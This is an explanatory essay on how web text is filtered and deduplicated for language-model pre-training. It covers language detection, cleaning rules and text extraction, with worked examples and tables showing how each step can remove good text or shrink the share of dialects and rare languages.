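# Filtering and deduplicating pre-training data: what gets lost, whose text is removed, and the alternatives

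## How web pages become training text

Pre-training data filtering means deleting unwanted text from the pre-training corpus, the enormous body of text from which a large language model first learns. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts it to make the token that actually followed more likely. Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but they build on what it learned from the corpus.

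Most of that text comes from the web. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but crawling at scale takes money and expertise (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Builders of open corpora therefore usually start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that gives away an archive of web pages. It publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and the archive now exceeds ten petabytes. The October 2026 snapshot alone holds 2.16 billion pages.

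Very little of this text reaches a model. Raw web text is mostly poor material, full of menus, advertisements, cookie notices, keyword lists and gibberish. Training on each token takes computation, so a developer who can train on only a few trillion tokens would rather use better text. The gains from filtering can be large. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a heavily filtered corpus and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. The model scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but its training took 6.6 times as much computation. Duplicates are a separate problem, because a model trained on the same passage many times tends to memorise it. But pre-training usually makes only one or a few passes over the corpus, so removing too much text can leave too little to train on.

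### The usual steps

A typical pipeline runs through text extraction, language identification, cleaning rules, a quality classifier, a content filter, deduplication and sampling.

Text extraction turns a page's HTML into plain text. Common Crawl supplies each page both as a raw download (WARC) and as extracted text (WET), which keeps a lot of menu text and boilerplate. Li and colleagues applied the same cleaning rules to three extractions of the same pages and trained a model on each. On an average of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained on WET text scored 20.7, while the models trained on the output of two dedicated extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5. Extraction can also lose text, and later counts of deleted text don't include this loss. The Reflection Team (2026), in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, describes a parser that its company wrote because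 open-source parsers often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

Language identification labels each document with a language and a confidence score, and the developer keeps the documents that score above a threshold. For the English corpus FineWeb, the threshold was 0.65, and about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed it, according to *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025).

Cleaning rules are simple tests of a page's form, such as its word count, how much of its text is repeated, and the share of its lines that end in punctuation. A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents. Developers train it either on a reference set of texts it should treat as good or on grades that a larger language model gave to sample pages. Content filters target pornography, toxic language and similar material. Many use a blocklist, which is a list of words or web addresses, and delete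 any page that matches an entry. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical text and usually leaves one copy.

Sampling then determines how often each remaining document appears in training, and it leaves some out entirely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes sorting web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then drawing from the 480 buckets at different rates. After extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication, 9.67 billion web documents remained. The final mix contains 3.15 billion of them, so about two thirds were left out at this stage.

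### The order varies

Deduplication takes a lot of computation, so developers typically leave it until last, when there is less text to compare. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, follows this order: extraction, language check, cleaning rules, masking of personal data, quality classifier, and deduplication. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb2, a corpus in more than a thousand languages, before filtering it. They were running many filtering experiments and wanted each one to show how the finished dataset would perform, without a later deduplication step changing the result. Li and colleagues deduplicated after applying rules and before running the classifier. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another English corpus, removed exact copies early, cutting 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of web addresses then removed only another 5.5%.

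The order of the steps can change which text survives, because two of them depend on the whole pool of documents. A classifier set to keep the top tenth of documents will keep a different tenth depending on what else is still in the pool. Deduplication keeps one page from a cluster of near-copies, chosen at random in FineWeb's case. If that page then fails a rule that one of the discarded copies would have passed, the text is lost. Running the rules before deduplication avoids this. Order makes no difference among tests applied to one document at a time, since a page that fails any of them is removed.

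The order of the steps also determines which one a deletion is attributed to. A rule late in the pipeline can look mild because earlier steps have already deleted most of what it would have caught.

### The scale of deletion

Li and colleagues also released the raw material for their corpus, a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens drawn from all of Common Crawl before 2023. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran standard filters over a random sample of this pool and counted the tokens each filter left. Their study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, examines whether a large enough training budget makes filtering pointless. The "RefinedWeb rules" in the table are cleaning rules that Li and colleagues adopted from a 2023 English web corpus, and DCLM-Baseline is their finished corpus.

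| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English filter alone | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | Documents without heavy repetition of lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | Documents with at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Documents that pass these three filters and others like them | 13% |
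| DCLM-Baseline | What remains after deduplication and a quality classifier as well | 2.1% |

The last figure is probably slightly too high. The sample held about 670 million tokens, and a small sample has a lower proportion of duplicates than the whole pool because most copies of a page fall outside it. At full scale, DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool's 240 trillion.

The table's three single-filter retention rates (the share of text that each filter keeps) cannot be multiplied to get a combined rate, because the filters overlap. Multiplying them gives 6.4%, but the RefinedWeb rules, which include all three filters and others, keep 13%. A page in Thai, for example, fails the English filter and will usually fail the stop-word rule too, so multiplying the rates counts its removal twice. Multiplication works only when each rate is measured on the text that the previous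 filter kept.

More recent pipelines also delete most of what they start with. *Olmo 3* reports starting with 252.6 billion documents, with 38.8 billion left after the rules and the English filter, and 9.7 billion after deduplication, just under 4% of the starting number. For Beam, the Reflection Team started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion after removing exact copies. The English pages among these held 111 trillion tokens, and the team processed the rest separately. Removing near-duplicates reduced the English text to 52.7 trillion tokens, rules then reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers to 9.7 trillion. Percentages from different pipelines are hard to compare because some pipelines count documents and others count tokens, and each starts counting at a different point.

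### Static filters and two complaints about them

Every step before sampling is normally a static filter, which keeps or deletes each document once, before training, with no later revision. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *ToReMi*, blame static filtering for losing valuable data and introducing bias. These two criticisms are often made together, but a pipeline can have one problem without the other.

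A widely copied set of cleaning rules comes from MassiveWeb, the web portion of the training data for DeepMind's Gopher model. The Reflection Team applied those rules, at their original thresholds, to the web pages on science, code and mathematics that it had selected for Beam. The rules would have deleted between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of these domains, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13% of the distinct text in Beam's training mixture. The team had judged these pages good, partly using grades from a language model, so the figure measures a disagreement between two filters, though a very large one.

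The complaint about bias concerns the mix of text that remains. Representational bias here means a change in how much of the corpus represents a group, dialect, region or topic, or in how the corpus portrays it. When Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb with a classifier for educational value, the result leaned heavily toward teaching, history and politics and away from business, entertainment and travel, which was more or less the intention. The term "quality filter" makes such shifts easy to overlook. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, acknowledges in a footnote that the term does not appropriately describe the outcome of filtering.

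Wasting good text and skewing the corpus are separate problems. A filter that deleted 90% of all documents at random would waste a vast amount of good text without skewing what remains, and loosening it would fix the problem completely. A filter that deleted every page in one small dialect and nothing else would hardly shrink the corpus but would remove the dialect entirely. The problem there is the difference between the rate at which the filter keeps the dialect and the rate at which it keeps everything else.

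Bias may also have little to do with filters being static. A filter rerun every week with the same criterion would skew the corpus in the same direction each time. But static filtering does mean that a deleted document stays out even if the developer's budget later grows or the document turns out to be needed.

### How a filter changes a group's share

The skew follows from simple arithmetic. Let s be a group's share of the pool before filtering, r the group's retention rate, and q the retention rate of everyone else. Out of the whole pool, s·r survives from the group and (1−s)·q survives from the rest, so the group's new share is

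s·r / (s·r + (1−s)·q)

Suppose a group wrote 1% of the pool, and a filter keeps 10% of the group's text and 20% of everyone else's. The group's surviving text is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 of the original pool, and everyone else's is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198. The group's share of the filtered text is 0.001 / 0.199, or about 0.5%, which is roughly half its original share.

The same relation is easier to handle as odds, meaning the group's share divided by everyone else's. Filtering multiplies those odds by r/q. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so even a very strict filter leaves all shares unchanged if it keeps the same fraction of everyone's text. A gap of a given size between the rates therefore reduces the group's share more when the filter keeps little text. If the filter keeps 95% of other text and 90% of the group's, the group's share falls from 1% to about 0.95%. If it keeps 10% and 5%,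 the gap is still five points, but the share falls to about 0.5%.

The ratios multiply over several steps. If five filters in a row each keep 50% of the general text that reaches them and 45% of the group's, 3.1% of the general text and 1.8% of the group's are left at the end. A group that began with 1% of the pool then makes up about 0.6% of what remains. An auditor who looked at only one of these filters might well let it pass. As with the filters in the table, each rate has to be measured on the text that reaches that step. Multiplying five rates measured separately on the raw pool would give the wrong answer if the filters tend to catch the same pages.

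A group of pages can lose most of its text and still make up a larger share of what remains. Between sorting pages by subject and the end of filtering, the Beam pipeline removed 65% of the tokens on mathematical web pages and more than 91% of those on the other pages counted. Mathematics therefore rose from 0.8% of the tokens to 3.1%. A builder worried about running short of mathematical text would look at how much was removed, while one worried about the balance of subjects would look at the change in share.

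The formula also covers sampling if r and q stand for the average number of times that training uses each token. They can then exceed 1, because developers repeat text they value. In the final mixture for Beam, multilingual web text makes up 12.2% of the distinct tokens. Training used that text 0.71 times on average and everything else about 1.9 times, so multilingual web text made up only 5% of the tokens used in training.

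## Detecting the language of a page

An English filter deletes most raw web text. The developer of an English corpus wants most of that text removed, so the harm comes from pages the detector mislabels. If it labels an English page as Danish, an English corpus loses the page, while a multilingual corpus files it under Danish. In a small language, such misfiled pages can outnumber the pages actually written in it.

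### How a detector picks a label

Most detectors for web text work from character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. The word "then" contains the two-character runs "th", "he" and "en" and the three-character runs "the" and "hen". A developer trains a small classifier on text in many languages, and training sets how strongly each run counts for or against each language. The classifier combines the evidence from all the runs in a new page into one score per language, with the scores adding up to 1. It labels the page with the highest-scoring language and uses that score as its confidence.

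CLD3, a Google detector for 107 languages, passes the n-gram counts through a small neural network with one hidden layer. fastText, an open-source text classifier, averages the learned vectors for a text's n-grams and uses the average to score each label. Its usual language-detection model has 176 labels, and FineWeb's English filter uses it. GlotLID has the same design but 1,880 labels, including separate ones for different scripts and for junk such as garbled PDFs. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID for FineWeb2 because of this coverage. In their training tests, it did better than the 176-label model on languages with plenty of text and slightly worse on those with little.

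A large language model isn't necessarily better at identifying languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared GlotLID with several OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts with a given label that are labelled correctly) and recall (the share of texts in a language that get the right label). On 76 widely supported languages, GlotLID scored 93.5 and GPT-5 scored 91.8. On African languages the scores were 90.6 and 66.6, but GlotLID had an advantage there because both its training data and the tests included Bible text.

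### Setting the cutoff

Older multilingual corpora applied one cutoff to every language: 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. But confidence runs lower in some languages than in others, often because a close relative takes part of the score. Penedo and colleagues therefore set a separate cutoff for each language:

cutoff = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The cutoff for a language label is the median confidence score of all documents with that label minus the standard deviation of those scores, but it can't go below 0.3 or above 0.9. With a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the cutoff is 0.83.

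To test the formula, they trained small models in nine languages, changing only the cutoff. In Arabic, a cutoff of 0.9 removed 5.4% of the documents and raised the average benchmark score from 14.9 to 16.1, where 0 means random guessing. The formula's cutoff was in or very near the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages. It was too low for Chinese and too high for Hindi. In Hindi, it would delete about a fifth of the documents, but the best scores came from deleting 5% to 10%.

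In the unusual case of Swahili, half of the documents with that label had a confidence below about 0.19, so the formula used its minimum cutoff of 0.3, which still removed 64.2% of them. The score rose from 8.8 with no cutoff to 10.9. Penedo and colleagues describe a value around 0.3 as the best for Swahili, but in their results a cutoff of 0.544, which removed 70%, scored 11.6. I would give that difference little weight, since the scores for the loosest cutoffs varied between 8.7 and 9.7 with no pattern.

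These scores measure how useful the surviving text is for training. They can't show how much of the deleted 64% was real Swahili.

### Dialects, short texts and mixed pages

A confidence cutoff is most likely to remove text that resembles two languages. Suppose a detector gives a page 0.55 for English and 0.40 for Scots. It labels the page English, but FineWeb deletes the page because 0.55 is below its cutoff of 0.65.

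The best-studied dialect is African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans and also called African American English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that language detectors did worse on AAL tweets than on tweets associated with white speakers. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, extended the test from 200 tweets to 20,000. They used census data for the places people tweeted from to estimate which words were associated with each demographic group, then picked tweets whose wording aligned strongly with one group. Nearly all the tweets were in English, so a perfect detector would label nearly all of them as English.

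| Detector | AAL-like tweets, up to 5 words | White-aligned tweets, up to 5 words | AAL-like tweets, over 15 words | White-aligned tweets, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter's own | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

On the shortest tweets, Twitter's detector would cut the ratio of AAL-like to white-aligned text by 27% (54.0 / 73.7 = 0.73). On the longest, the gap was at most a few points, and Twitter's detector did better on the AAL-like tweets. Most web pages are longer than 15 words, so a whole-page detector probably removes a much smaller share of articles in AAL than of short posts and comments. The study is old and did not test CLD3 or fastText.

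A stricter cutoff wouldn't necessarily help, because detectors can assign high confidence to the wrong language. The open-source detector langid.py labelled "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The problem isn't confined to AAL. The AboutMe study, covered in a later section, found that detectors can also miss English from some non-anglophone regions.

Language detection can keep a text without identifying its variety. For example, it often fails to separate European Portuguese from the far more common Brazilian variety. To build a European Portuguese corpus, *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) kept FineWeb2's Portuguese cutoff of 0.799 but first removed every page whose address had a .br domain or a marker such as "/pt-br". This is a crude substitute for detecting the variety, since a Brazilian author's page on a .com site can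 still get in.

A single label can't describe a page in several languages. mC4 labels whole documents, while OSCAR, another Common Crawl corpus, labels each line. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) labelled every sentence, took the most common label as the document's language and kept only the sentences that matched it. This removed a lot of noise, but they acknowledge that it may also have removed text from multilingual pages. People sometimes disagree about the right label too. Annotators for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gave the same line two different labels in 2,043 cases, and in 1,218 of these both labels were kinds of Arabic.

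If a language detector has no label for a language, the pipeline either deletes text in that language or files it under another one. Caswell and colleagues found that most of their text labeled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because their detector had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic. GlotLID's 1,880 labels reduce such errors, but most of the more than 7,000 languages people speak still have no label.

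### Why false matches swamp rare languages

Even a very accurate detector can produce a corpus that is mostly in the wrong language. Let x be the language's share of all pages, r the detector's recall, and f its false-positive rate, meaning the share of pages in other languages that wrongly get this label. The precision on the web is then

x·r / (x·r + (1−x)·f)

If a language accounts for 1 page in 100,000, then 100 of every 10 million pages are in that language. A detector with 98% recall finds 98 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.01%, it also mislabels about 1,000 of the other 9,999,900 pages. The resulting corpus has roughly 1,098 pages, of which 98 are in the language, so its precision is about 9%.

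On a test set split evenly between this language and others, the same detector would have a precision of 99.99%. High precision on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles rare languages on the web. To reach 90% precision on the web at the same recall, this detector could make only about one false match per 900,000 pages.

Caswell and colleagues built a CLD3-type detector for 224 languages, with a median F1 score of 96.8 on test data, and ran it over about 100 billion web documents. For most of the languages, the resulting text was too noisy to use. When annotators checked samples from 17 languages in the crawl, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%.

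The false matches also followed patterns. Half of the text labelled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because letter sequences such as "ess" and "essa" are very common in Oromo. Most of the text labelled Chechen was Russian with a space after every letter. The Varhadi corpus filled up with badly encoded PDFs. Nigerian Pidgin resembles English, so even a small error rate on English pages produces an enormous number of false matches.

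Published corpora had the same problem. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of about 100 lines from 205 single-language corpora in five public collections. The volunteers found no correct sentences in the samples from 15 of these corpora. Across the mC4 languages they checked, an average of 16.0% of sentences were in the wrong language and another 11.4% weren't language at all. When each language is weighted by its size, these averages fall to 2.3% and 5.0%, so an overall quality figure can look good even when many small corpora are poor. But the volunteers checked a disproportionate number of small languages, so the unweighted averages probably overstate the error rate for a typical language in the collection.

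Detectors still struggle with web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had people label 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 languages and tested eight detectors on them. The table compares some of the F1 scores with those on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences.

| Detector | FLORES+, supported languages | Web lines, supported languages | Web lines, all 109 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
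| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| fastText (a version for about 200 languages) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| CLD2 (CLD3's predecessor) | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |

The last column gives a detector a score of zero for any language it doesn't support. The columns cover different sets of languages, so part of each drop may come from the mix of languages rather than the messiness of web text. But the web scores may still be too high. The team used existing detectors to find pages for people to label, so text that those detectors all miss had little chance of entering the test. Some volunteers could label very little because the detectors had found so few pages in their language.

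### Repairing rare-language corpora

Word lists can catch many false matches, since an English sentence mislabelled as Oromo contains hardly any Oromo words. Caswell and colleagues deleted every sentence in which fewer than 20% of the words appeared in a list for the language, which raised precision for Oromo from 5% to 78%. The method fails for closely related languages, which share too many words, so they also tried keeping only sentences with at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin. A larger neural detector raised median precision the most, to 71.2%, but reached only 33% for Oromo. Precision for Swiss German stayed at 2% with either word-list method and reached 16% with the neural detector.

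Penedo and colleagues adapted the distinctive-word method for FineWeb2, where false matches made up more than 90% of some rare-language corpora. They counted a word as distinctive of a language if at least 85% of its occurrences in reference texts across all the languages were in that language. They measured contamination as the share of documents without any distinctive words, and it exceeded 10% in about a third of 1,900 languages. In those languages, they deleted the documents without distinctive words unless the web address suggested the right language. For Nigerian Pidgin, they kept any page with "naija" or ".ng" in its address.

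Native speakers then labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Real documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.10% | 27.21% | 95.24% |
| Bavarian | 69.45% | 94.90% | 97.77% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% | 88.57% |

The repair worked well for Bavarian, but most of the Gilaki corpus was still not Gilaki. It barely helped for Moroccan Arabic, and about 96% of what remained was not Moroccan Arabic. The last column is unreliable for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic because the samples contained only 42 and 35 real documents in those languages.

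A word list can also fail when the text used to build it contains other languages. At one stage the FineWeb2 pipeline had collected two terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, and most of it was English and German. A rule requiring common Dagbani words should have removed the English and German text. But Penedo and colleagues had built the word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list contained English words. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the text labeled as Dagbani.

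Text in the right language can still come from a very narrow range of sources. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them, or 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues give two causes. Many languages have little other text online, and the detector's clean training data for them often comes only from the Bible, which makes the detector more likely to pick out religious text. The figures don't show how much each cause contributes, so it is unclear how much everyday writing in these languages the detector is missing.

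### What English-only filtering removes besides other languages

Removing pages in other languages also removes the things their speakers write about and photograph. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured this in *No Filter* using image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They trained one set of models on web images with English captions and another on images from the whole web, with non-English captions translated into English. Both sets trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs.

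| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Naming household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western images | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, choosing the right caption for an image | 59.3% | 54.0% |

Both sets of models were trained only on English text, so the first two rows can't reflect a difference in language skills. The English filter had removed useful pictures. One model trained on the filtered data mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. The filter also widened the accuracy gap on household items between the highest and lowest income groups, from 27.4 percentage points with worldwide data to 32.5. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and COCO would have concluded that the filter was an improvement.

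The effect may differ in size for text-only models, which can learn about Tehran from English text. But the image-text results suggest that a developer can keep most of the filter's benefit without discarding all the data it rejects. When Pouget and colleagues mixed five parts of the English-caption data with one part of the worldwide data, landmark accuracy rose from 43.8% to 46.4%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed almost the same, at 70.3%.

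## Cleaning by rules

A page in the right language can still be a keyword list, a login screen or a block of advertising. Cleaning rules are meant to remove such pages based on their form. They take little computation, even on billions of pages, and a developer can check why a page failed. But they don't measure meaning, so they also delete good text that looks like junk.

Most open pipelines borrow their rules from two corpora, C4 and MassiveWeb. Google researchers built C4 from one 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and several of its rules delete single lines from a page. DeepMind's rules for MassiveWeb, usually called the Gopher rules, keep or delete whole pages.

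| Rule | Meant to catch | Good text it can also hit |
|---|---|---|
| C4: delete lines that don't end in a punctuation mark | Menus, buttons | Poetry, ingredient lists, captions, table rows, code |
| C4: delete pages containing a curly bracket | Stray program code | Programming tutorials, some mathematical formulas |
| C4: delete short lines and very short pages | Menu items, near-empty pages | Verse, dialogue, captions |
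| Gopher: keep pages of 50 to 100,000 words | Near-empty pages, data dumps | Short poems, product descriptions, whole books |
| Gopher: allow at most one symbol per ten words, and bullet points on at most 90% of lines | Keyword lists, spam | Code, product lists |
| Gopher: require at least two common words such as "the" | Gibberish, other languages | Tables, code, parts lists |
| Gopher: limit repeated lines and phrases | Spam, crawling errors | Song lyrics, tables, code |

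The last column is based only on the wording of the rules, so it doesn't measure how much good text they delete. C4 also deletes pages that contain a word from a blocklist, a rule that a later section covers.

Rules like these remove a lot of text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) applied the Gopher rules and then deleted unwanted lines, such as counters reading "3 likes". If the deleted lines made up more than 5% of a page, it dropped the whole page. These steps reduced the share of the crawl's documents that remained from 48% to 23%.

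### Three rules on one page

Take an invented recipe page with ten lines and 54 words.

| Line | Words | Ends in punctuation | Under 30 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandma's lentil soup | 3 | No | Yes |
| This soup is cheap, filling and better on the second day. | 11 | Yes | No |
| 2 cups red lentils | 4 | No | Yes |
| 1 onion, chopped | 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 cloves garlic | 3 | No | Yes |
| 1 tsp cumin | 3 | No | Yes |
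| 6 cups water | 3 | No | Yes |
| Fry the onion and garlic in oil until they are soft. | 11 | Yes | No |
| Add the lentils, cumin and water and simmer for 25 minutes. | 11 | Yes | No |
| Serves 4 | 2 | No | Yes |

The Gopher length rule requires at least 50 words, so the page just passes.

C4's punctuation rule keeps only the three full sentences and removes the title, the ingredients and the number of servings. The remaining text calls for lentils and water but gives no amounts.

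A third rule, from FineWeb, deletes any page on which at least 67% of the lines have fewer than 30 characters. Seven of the ten original lines are that short, so the rule deletes the whole recipe. With one more long line, such as "Season with salt and lemon juice before serving.", the share would fall to 7 in 11, or 64%, and the page would be kept.

Unlike the other two rules, C4's punctuation rule removes text from the page, so the order of the rules matters here. If that rule runs first, 33 words are left, and the page fails the 50-word minimum it would otherwise have passed.

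### FineWeb's tests

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested rules with ablations, training models whose data differed in a single processing step. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 28 billion tokens. For each version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores.

Penedo and colleagues started with C4's rules because models trained on C4 still did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% and a rule on word length removed 4.3%, and each gave a small gain. Together, all the rules except the punctuation rule removed only about 7% of the tokens and raised the score more than the punctuation rule did alone, so they adopted those rules and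 left out the punctuation rule.

They then looked for rules that would remove less text. They computed more than 50 statistics on two versions of a 2013 snapshot, one of which had proved to be worse training data in an earlier test. Where the worse version had noticeably more pages in some range of a statistic, they set a threshold to remove the pages in that range. This produced 16 candidate rules, and they kept three.

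| FineWeb deletes a page if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
| At least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.4% or 3.7% (the paper gives both) |
| Any of the three applies | About 22% |

The three rules together raised the average score on eight benchmarks by about 1%. The softer punctuation rule would keep the whole soup recipe because 30% of its lines end in punctuation.

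I put little weight on the ranking of the individual rules, because all 16 candidates scored between 42.0 and 42.9. A rule on average line length scored 42.12 when it deleted every failing page. A variant that apparently deleted a random half of those pages scored 42.93, the highest of all. Noise probably explains much of that difference.

One of the rejected candidates applied the 12% punctuation rule but spared pages on which no line ends in punctuation, which would include many poems, tables and product lists. It removed 5.82% of the tokens instead of 10.14%, and the average score was only 0.13 points lower.

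The tests also provide little evidence about the rules' drawbacks. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a rule that deleted 30% of the corpus had no disadvantage against one that deleted 3%. That difference could matter a great deal to a developer who is short of text. The eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense in English. None of them tests whether a model can write a program, read a table or continue a poem, so a rule could delete nearly all code, tables and poetry without lowering the score. Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb probably contains little code and suggest adding a separate code dataset.

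Another option is to exempt some pages from some of the rules. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) requires every page to have at least 50 words and to stay within limits on repetition. Pages that a classifier scores above 0.3 for mathematics or web code then skip the remaining tests. One of those tests deletes pages on which more than 60% of the words are not alphabetic, which could easily remove a page of equations. The exemption addresses part of the problem the Reflection Team found when it tried the original Gopher rules on Beam's technical pages. But repetitive code can still exceed the repetition limits, and recipes and poems get no exemption.

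### Thresholds in other languages

Filter thresholds set for English often don't suit other languages. Chinese words have fewer characters than English words and German words have more, so an English limit on average word length works for neither. Chinese and Thai don't separate words with spaces, so even a word count depends on the program that splits the text. When a language had no such program, Penedo and colleagues used one from a related language for FineWeb2, such as the Italian one for Sicilian.

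The stop-word rule needs adapting too. Where English has "the", German has "der", "die" and "das", so a stop-word list of fixed length would cover different amounts of ordinary text in English and German. FineWeb2 instead treats every word above a certain frequency as a stop word, and still requires two of them per page.

For the other thresholds, Penedo and colleagues compared five methods.

| Method | How it sets the threshold for a new language |
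|---|---|
| English | Keeps the English threshold |
| MeanStd | Puts it as many standard deviations from the mean as in English |
| Quantile | Removes the same share of text as the English threshold removes in English |
| 10Tail | Removes the most extreme 10% of a reference corpus |
| MedianRatio | Scales the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians |

They calculated thresholds from Wikipedia and from Common Crawl, and tested three groups of rules separately: FineWeb's own rules, Gopher's repetition rules and Gopher's other rules. They skipped any combination in which a single rule would delete more than 75% of the text in one of the test languages, and any that would delete nothing. That left 23 settings, including a no-filter baseline for each group. They trained one model per setting in each of nine languages, for a total of 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens.

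The English thresholds passed the initial check for only one of the three groups of rules, the repetition rules. Their average rank there was 4.22 among seven options, compared with 6.22 for no filtering and 2.22 for the best option, MeanStd with Common Crawl statistics. Repetition probably varies less between languages than word length or punctuation does.

For FineWeb's own rules, the best method was 10Tail with Wikipedia statistics, which deleted 40% of the text on average. For Gopher's other rules, it was Quantile, also with Wikipedia statistics, which deleted an average of 47%. Taking thresholds from Wikipedia has the drawback of treating the form of an encyclopedia article as normal. Both choices rest on average ranks, so a different method may be better for a particular language.

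Adding the chosen rules to the pipeline raised the overall score in every test language. But reading comprehension, one part of that score, fell from 17.8 to 15.5 in Turkish and from 17.0 to 16.2 in Thai, on a scale where 0 is random guessing.

### Text lost during extraction

Cleaning rules work on the output of the text extractor, so the choice of extractor affects which pages pass. For example, a page may fail the short-line rule if the extractor puts every table cell on its own line.

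Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, extracted text from the same pages with three common tools, Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, and ran each version through the DCLM-Baseline pipeline. Of all the pages that survived in any version, 61% survived in only one. Models trained on the different versions had similar scores on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the difference. Among websites with at least 50 surviving pages, 7.6% depended on a single tool for at least four fifths of those pages.

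Combining the three versions gave up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication. Reaching 71% required loosening the quality classifier's cutoff for two of the tools. Training on the combined corpus gave an MMLU score of 50.8, slightly below the 52.9 for the smaller original corpus. Getting a similar amount of text by loosening the cutoff for Resiliparse alone gave only 47.4. Pages that one extractor had spoiled were evidently better than those the classifier had ranked lower.

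Standard benchmarks also do not show what happens to tables. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix in which 20% of the data came from pages with tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Extractor | What it does with tables | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | Separates cells with spaces, but sometimes merges columns | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | Tries to keep the table format, but can lose cell contents | 3.7 |
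| jusText | Usually removes the table | 1.6 |

A model trained without the added table pages scored 1.1, so a model learned almost nothing about tables from pages extracted with jusText. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, models trained on jusText's output scored up to 3.6 points lower than those trained on the other tools' output.

*WCXB* (2026), a benchmark with several types of web page, measures the lost text directly. Trafilatura, which FineWeb uses, recovered 69.5% of the passages that an extractor should keep. Resiliparse recovered 74.5% but let through more boilerplate, 22.8% against Trafilatura's 6.6%. The best tool's lead over Trafilatura came mainly from pages that aren't articles, so a developer who checks an extractor only on news stories and blog posts will probably underestimate its losses.

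An extractor can include its own cleaning rule. jusText checks for stop words as it extracts text, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that this removes pages without recognisable language.

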